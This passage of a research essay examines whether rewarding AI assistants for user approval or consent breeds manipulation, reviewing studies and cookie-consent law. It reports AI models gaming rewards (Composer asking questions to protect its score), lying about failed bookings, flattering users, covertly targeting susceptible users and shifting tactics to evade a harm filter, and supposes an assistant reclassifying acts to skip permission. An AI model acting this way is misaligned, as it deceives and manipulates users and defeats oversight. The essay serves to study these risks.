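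Training has also taught a model to misuse questions. Cursor trains another model, Composer, partly on feedback from live users. At one point Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits. Composer was using questions to protect its score, not to influence the answers. Alice could see something similar if her reward made asking safer than acting.

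### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a chatbot learns to manipulate users when manipulation raises its reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and scored each conversation. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones.

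One of their four settings closely resembles a request for consent. A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as gambling or skipping medication, and asks the chatbot for advice. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. As with the finance assistant, the chatbot's message affects the user's decision, which affects the reward. After training, the chatbot left out the drawbacks, and users chose the harmful act much more often. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, because harmful choices don't usually please people so reliably.

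In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

#### The two percent

In a third setting, users talk to the chatbot as they would to a therapist about problems such as drinking, overspending or violence. The researchers first assumed that every user would reward the chatbot for encouraging these habits, then reduced the share of such users to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from the notes about their lives and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

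Training can reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit even if only 2% of users are susceptible. Suppose encouraging the habit gains 1 point with a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation, so training would discourage it. If the chatbot could identify the susceptible users and encourage only them, it would gain an average of 0.02 points. It could find these users even if the notes didn't describe them as gullible. Alice's assistant may have far more information about its customers than this chatbot had about its users, and her average figures would hardly change if it slanted requests to one customer in fifty.

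Williams and colleagues think paid raters are less exposed to this, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate it. The model can still learn tricks that work on the average rater. Having an independent reviewer score the assistant's messages has the same advantage, as long as the assistant can't learn much about the reviewer.

#### Safety data and filters

The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This had little effect on the chatbot's behavior but improved its results on published safety tests, so the tests overstated the improvement. Even without the added examples, tests for toxicity and sycophancy often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original.

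The researchers also used another language model to find harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. This usually helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about its bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch. This kind of change was predicted in the earlier table on tests of valid consent.

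When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Alice therefore couldn't rely on the finance assistant's private notes to expose a slanted request, because they might mention only the woman's extra $2,000 a year.

This is strong evidence that training can produce manipulation where the reward favors it. The chatbot started out well behaved, changed within a few rounds, and had only random variation in its own responses to learn from. Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments can't establish that real users would reward such behavior, because the researchers built the simulated users to do so. They also provide little evidence about slow changes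 like the year of inflation figures. When the researchers tried to optimize over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and did not make the chatbot noticeably more harmful.

### Ratings from real users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

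The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user ratings can favor agreeable responses. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

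The case suggests that real ratings can push training toward pleasing people at their expense. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead largely because of their reaction. User approval was part of both the training and the test, so the test was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval. Alice would repeat this mistake if she trained her assistant on consent and then judged it by its consent rate.

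#### When users like what harms them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar problem in ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether each could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' own value judgments, or take over decisions that depended on users' values.

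Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Using these ratings as a reward might therefore favor such conversations.

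Ratings were mixed when the transcript showed signs of actual harm. Users who had come to believe something false still gave better ratings than average, but those who had acted against their own values gave much worse ones, often because they already regretted what they had done. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then said it didn't sound like them. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for harm mainly when they have noticed it. A woman who agreed to a slanted plan and never discovered the slant would probably give the assistant a thumbs-up.

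None of this shows that the risky behavior caused the good ratings. People who want reassurance may give high ratings to any answer, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful one. Most of the users also sought agreement or instructions, so Claude was often reinforcing what they already thought. The finance assistant, by contrast, would have to change the woman's mind, which may please her less.

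Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts which response people would prefer and serves as a reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference to the AI, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 responses to each, and selected those the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering responses. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have removed most of the incentive found in the raw ratings but didn't create a reliable incentive against disempowering responses.

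### How much one conversation can change

The finance assistant also needs to be able to change people's answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

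| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid for preparation time, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

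A fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Donating is closer to consent than changing an opinion is, because participants agreed to give up money, although £1 is far less than someone's savings.

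The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Alice could therefore weaken the assistant's influence by making its messages shorter and slower, but this would also leave it less room to explain the plan.

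Persuading people with information may not produce informed consent, since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to, and false claims left people feeling that they had learned a lot just as often as true ones did. So even if the woman says she feels informed, Alice can't tell whether she was.

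Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. These results only weakly support the idea that one conversation can permanently change what the woman wants, though a year of daily messages might do more. A brief effect would still be enough for the pension merger, because the assistant needs her agreement only once and she may not be able to reverse the merger.

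These experiments show that an AI can influence people, at least paid volunteers who agreed to chat with a stranger. But the researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the results don't show whether an assistant would learn to do this from a reward for consent.

### Permission by habit

The finance assistant may not need to persuade anyone if people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approve 97% of its requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of its plans. They evidently pay more attention when asked about the whole task. Most of the individual requests are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve them too.

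To test how closely people read these requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

An assistant could use fatigue to manufacture consent even if each request is honest and easy to refuse. People agree to a risky request about 83% of the time when the assistant makes it at the start, and about 95% of the time when it asks fifty harmless questions first. With a stake of 10 points, waiting gains the assistant 1.2 points, minus the effort of asking the other questions. Under a consent bonus, those fifty questions would earn points as well.

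Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The figures show that people can come to agree out of habit, but not that an agent took advantage of this.

### An experiment that would test the question

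Researchers could test Alice's problem directly by training several copies of one language model as the finance assistant, each with a different consent term. Each copy would first send every simulated customer one request for the reorganization, so the copies could differ only in how they asked. After that, it could ask about anything, including pointless transfers. The points in the table follow from the earlier model, in which the reorganization is worth 10 points and a pointless transfer loses 2.

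| Consent term | Gain from a yes to the reorganization | Gain from a yes to a pointless transfer | Predicted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Acts whatever the answer, no added slant |
| Bonus of 5 | 5 | 3 | Some slant, many pointless requests |
| Penalty of 20 | 10 | 0 | More slant, no pointless requests |
| Penalty of 20 and a refusal credit matched to each act | 0 | 0 | No added slant, little effort to explain |

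The researchers should measure customers' attitudes as well as their answers. Before and after each conversation, they would privately ask each simulated customer how much cash she wanted to keep and what she thought the plan involved. The assistant would never see these replies, and they would not affect its reward.

Simulated customers also allow a comparison that isn't possible with real people. The researchers could run the same customer many times with the trained assistant and many times with a fixed, plain request. The difference in how often the customer agreed would be the assistant's effect. The researchers could also decide in advance which customers the plan suits. A good explanation should raise agreement among those customers and lower it among the others, while a slanted one would probably raise it in both groups.

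Average results could hide the most serious effect. With 1,000 customers for each consent term and about half agreeing, the margin of error for a difference between two copies would be roughly 4 percentage points. If 2% of the customers were easy to sway and the assistant got all of them to agree instead of half, the overall rate would rise by only 1 point. The researchers would have to include many more such customers in the final test than in training, and report those customers' results separately. They should also repeat each training run several times, because one copy might come across a slanted request by chance and another might not.

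In a longer version, the assistant could send messages for a simulated year, and researchers could then measure whether customers still wanted a cash cushion. This would test for lasting changes in preferences, but it would need a more stable method of training on long conversations than Williams and colleagues had.

Simulated customers may be persuaded by different arguments than real people would be, so once training has stopped, the researchers could show the assistants' requests to volunteers managing imaginary savings. The test could follow the format of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants supervise an assistant through one simulated day involving 18 actions. Everyone sees the same descriptions of the actions, and the groups differ only in which actions need permission, run automatically or are blocked. In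 the consent experiment, the groups would instead differ in which reward was used to train the assistant that wrote the requests.

If the copy with the penalty obeyed refusals and its requests were no more slanted than those of the copy with no consent term, Yudkowsky's worry would matter less in practice than the arithmetic implies, at least for models of that ability. If every copy slanted its requests equally, the consent term would not be the cause, and the researchers would have to examine what the model had learned before it was rewarded for consent.

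## Evidence from firms and institutions judged by consent rates

Nobody has run that experiment on AI systems, but many companies already work under a rule like Alice's ban. European law forbids websites from storing or reading information on a visitor's device without consent, unless the site needs it to provide what the visitor asked for. Advertising cookies, the small files that let companies follow people from site to site, therefore need consent. The website that earns money from these cookies also designs the notice that asks for permission.

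In the earlier model of a single request, this is a ban on an act worth $v$ points, so raising the chance of a yes from $p$ to $q$ gains the website $(q-p)\,v$ minus the cost $k$. That cost is tiny per visitor because one change to the notice reaches everybody. As an invented example, suppose each consenting visitor is worth two cents, and a new layout that takes perhaps an afternoon to make raises agreement by 20 percentage points. A site with a million visitors a month then earns an extra $4,000 a month.

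European law combines a ban with rules on how websites ask for consent, which Alice's ban did not include. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Refusing must be as easy as accepting, and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent.

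### One click further away

Nouwens and colleagues tested how much the design of a consent notice changes people's answers. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they visited in their normal browsing. The researchers chose Americans so that real European notices would not interfere. Each participant answered 32 notices in eight designs, some of them banners across the screen and others barriers that blocked the page.

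| Change to the first page of the notice | Effect on acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Remove "Reject all" from a barrier | +22.0 |
| Remove "Reject all" from a banner | +23.1 |
| Use a barrier instead of a banner | No detectable effect |
| List the purposes of the tracking | −8.8 |
| List the companies that receive the data | −20.0 |
| List both | −11.9 |

With the button removed, participants could still refuse on a later page, but in 93% of cases they never went past the first. A single extra page had a large effect, so the eleven screens in the earlier example were more than necessary.

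Afterwards the researchers showed participants their own answers. Twenty-five said these did not fully match their ideal privacy settings, and they most often blamed the design of the notices. So the missing button probably did not just help people express a preference they already had.

The results for the longer lists suggest that more information can lower acceptance, which gives a website a reason to put the details on a second page. But listing the companies alone lowered acceptance more than listing both the companies and the purposes, so the amount of information can't be the whole explanation. Some company names, copied from real sites, looked like random characters, which may have put people off.

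The experiment was small, and most participants were young, university-educated people recruited through a mailing list and personal contacts. Nouwens and colleagues consider this sample a best case because such people should understand the notices better than most.

*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports a much larger set of experiments, with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Each visitor saw one of several notices in rotation. According to a summary by Nouwens and colleagues, acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the boxes were already ticked. The gap suggests that most people left the boxes as they found them. If so, many of them may not have made a decision.

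Technical wording and a link to the privacy policy had only minor effects. This is weak evidence about the finance assistant's slanted requests, because the researchers were comparing "uses cookies" with "collects your data" and weren't trying to persuade anyone. Also, about 85% of the site's visitors left within ten seconds, and people who barely read a notice will respond more to its buttons than to its words. The woman would presumably read a message about her pension.

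### How such designs become common

Many websites use consent-management platforms, companies that supply consent notices and record the answers. In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading platforms. Only 12.6% made rejecting everything as easy as accepting it. More than half had ticked optional boxes in advance, and about a third counted something other than an explicit answer as consent, such as scrolling or visiting the page. Only 11.8% met all three of the minimum conditions the researchers took from European law.

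*(Un)informed Consent* also reports that 57.4% of the notices in its sample steered visitors towards the less private option. *Cookiescanner* (2023) cites a study of 300 news sites in which 43% of notices obstructed refusal and 45.3% highlighted or hid choices. Matte, Bielova and Santos, cited by Nouwens and colleagues, found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent advertisers a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything.

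The platforms' own incentives may contribute to this. Their clients earn more when more people agree, and QuantCast, one of the largest platforms, publicized a consent rate above 90%. Nouwens and colleagues found that setup tools still let clients choose implied consent for European visitors, though the law does not recognize it. They accuse the platforms of ignoring illegal settings or even encouraging them. A high consent rate alone does not prove such conduct, since QuantCast's clients also had by far the best compliance of the five groups, at 26.2%.

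The survey also can't establish why a given website has its design. Nouwens and colleagues note that the website's operator may have chosen it, the platform may have encouraged it, or the site may have been running an old version.

A website owner could arrive at such a design without understanding visitors' psychology. *(Un)informed Consent* modified a free plug-in to rotate notices among visitors and log their clicks. A website could do the same and keep whichever notice got the most agreement. With 200 answers to each of two versions, the margin of error for the difference is about 10 percentage points, so an effect of 22 points would be easy to see. The resulting consent would be manufactured even if the owner never knew why the winning version worked.

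### Fines, and what companies can try next

Regulators have tried to stop firms from using the easiest way to raise consent rates, which is to make refusing harder than accepting. CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for doing this with cookies on their sites, according to Deceptive Design's *Cookies* (2025).

In October 2023, Google added a button that made it as easy to refuse personalized advertising cookies as to accept them when creating an account. CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) announced fines totalling €325 million, partly because, even with the button, users did not learn that opening an account depended on accepting advertising cookies of one kind or another. The fines also covered advertisements that Google had placed among Gmail users' emails without their consent. CNIL closed the accompanying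 order in September 2026, according to its *Cookies and tracking devices*, presumably because it was satisfied with Google's changes.

Other companies have found different ways around a refusal:

- **Raising the price of a no.** CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) reports that compliance is improving but that "cookie walls", which make acceptance a condition of using a service, are a growing practice. They are legal if consent remains free and the site presents the alternatives evenly.
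- **Ignoring the no.** Shein, the clothing retailer, placed new cookies even after visitors clicked "Refuse all", according to CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025). It received a fine of €150 million and announced an appeal.
- **Arguing that the act needs no consent.** In October 2026, CNIL fined two companies of the French retail group Fnac Darty €7 million. Their app had tracked users who refused, partly to train a recommendation algorithm. Journal du Net's *La CNIL inflige 7 millions d'euros d'amendes à Fnac Darty* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its recommendations were a service to customers and not targeted advertising.
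- **Making a yes hard to take back.** CNIL sent formal notices to Carrefour, Back Market and EDF in March 2026 over withdrawn consent. mind's *Cookies* (2026) reports that companies admit they cannot control data that has already gone to outside partners.

These cases fit the prediction that when a test blocks one method, another becomes the most rewarding, but they don't prove that the rules caused the shift. Cookie walls could have spread because advertising became less profitable, and CNIL gives no figures to support its remark.

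The fines may also be too small or too rare to deter much. In 2025, CNIL sanctioned 21 organizations over cookies and other trackers, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). Nouwens and colleagues had found about 600 noncompliant websites in a single British sample, though that was six years earlier. Google's and Shein's fines made up 98% of the total CNIL imposed in 2025 for all offences. Enforcement can also be slow. CNIL fined the French publisher of *Vanity Fair* €750,000 almost six years after the original complaint, according to a second announcement titled *Cookies placed without consent* (2025).

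Google's fines come to about €4.40 for each of the 74 million accounts affected by the cookie breach. CNIL does not say how much Google earned per account. It had already sanctioned Google over cookies in 2020 and 2021, and those penalties evidently did not deter the company. A company also has less reason to fear a fine if it expects to keep the money for years before anyone acts.

The largest recent American case concerned paid subscriptions. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of using manipulative web design to enroll millions of people in Prime without their consent, and then making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, on the second day of the trial (Alston & Bird, 2025), so the jury never ruled on the accusations. Fortune (2025) reports that the settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion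 in refunds for about 35 million customers.

That is about $71 per customer, or slightly less than five months of Prime at $14.99 a month. Someone who enrolled by accident and noticed only after six months would have paid Amazon more than that, though not all of it would have been profit. Cancellation matters because Amazon collects another payment each month a customer fails to cancel. The court order requires Amazon to simplify the cancellation process, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025).

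### The same trouble elsewhere in law

*Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) argues that such problems extend well beyond websites. American law has relied increasingly on consent over the past fifty years, while inequality, complicated contracts and a better understanding of human error have made it harder to believe in the consent people give. The paper mentions an experiment in which 98% of people joining a fake social network missed a term requiring them to hand over their firstborn child.

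In a plea bargain, a criminal defendant agrees to plead guilty and gives up a trial, usually in return for a lighter punishment. In 1970, Chief Justice Warren Burger explained that American courts had enough resources to function only if at least 90% of defendants pleaded guilty. Prosecutors write the offer, and they can make refusal more frightening by adding charges. An institution can therefore come to depend on a high rate of agreement even when no profit is involved, merely because it could not cope with many refusals. An AI company might be in a similar position if its assistants could not finish most tasks without permission.

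Levinson and Pozen describe four ways lawmakers respond. The most common is to lower the standard, so that a click counts as agreement whether or not anyone has read the terms. This is partly justified, because even poor consent gives some information about what people want, and a high standard would leave ordinary purchases open to legal challenge. Alice's equivalent would be to count every tap on "Approve" as consent, which would leave the incentive to manufacture it unchanged.

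Lawmakers can also strengthen the rules about consent, as the EU did. In the model, such rules reduce $q-p$, but only for the methods they name. Levinson and Pozen think these rules have had limited success. Required disclosures, for example, often give people too little information, too much, or the wrong kind.

A more drastic response is to regulate the act instead of the request for consent. If the law banned advertising based on tracking, $v$ would fall to zero and no website would have a reason to hide the "Reject all" button, but people who would gladly exchange their data for free services would lose that choice. Levinson and Pozen conclude that the case for relying on consent is weakest where consent mainly serves some other goal and keeps failing to achieve it, and suggest data privacy as an example. This remedy suits the finance assistant less well. Alice could forbid it to propose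 certain risky investments, but the woman has good reason to want to decide for herself whether to keep a cash cushion.

Levinson and Pozen prefer to change the conditions under which people agree, either by reducing the power of the stronger side or by letting the weaker side bargain together, as workers do through unions. The assistant's customers could similarly hire someone to negotiate how often it may ask for permission and what it must explain. Levinson and Pozen point out that this involves a "consent–consent tradeoff", because a union gets better terms partly by binding workers who would have preferred to negotiate alone. A customer who wanted more frequent proposals would have to accept the rule negotiated for everyone. They also concede that people often dismiss reforms on this scale as utopian.

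### From companies to AI systems

The pressure to design requests that get more agreement seems likely to apply to AI too. It requires only that permission is valuable, that the party who benefits also designs the request, and that some process selects the designs that get more agreement. Training can select them at least as well as a web designer comparing two versions of a consent banner.

The assistant could also look for unregulated routes. If Alice made it show "No" as prominently as "Yes", it could still make refusal inconvenient, much as a cookie wall does. It could also classify the pension merger as routine maintenance that needs no permission. Alice, not the assistant, should therefore decide which acts need consent.

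Companies face some restraints that an AI system may lack. They can anticipate lawsuits, and their managers can be personally at risk. Willkie's *FTC reaches historic $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon* (2025) reports that the FTC also charged two Amazon executives. An assistant responds to such risks only if its training or instructions reflect them. Websites can also lose visitors to competitors. The owner of the German shopping site would not let the researchers test a notice that blocked the page. The woman can't leave her assistant as easily if it already manages all her accounts.

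A website is also supposed to ask for consent before it collects any data, so its cookie notice has to persuade visitors it knows nothing about. Suppose that, of 100 visitors, 60 would accept one design and 50 would accept another, including 30 who would accept either. A website that shows everyone the same notice gets at most 60 acceptances. An assistant that knew which design each visitor would accept would get 80. The figures for cookies may therefore understate what an assistant could do.

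They may overstate it in another way. People dismiss cookie notices quickly because little seems to depend on them and they block the page people want. The woman has much more reason to think about her savings. Similarly, Claude Code's users rejected far more of its plans than of its individual actions. The 22-point effect of a missing button is therefore not an estimate of how far an assistant could move her answer.
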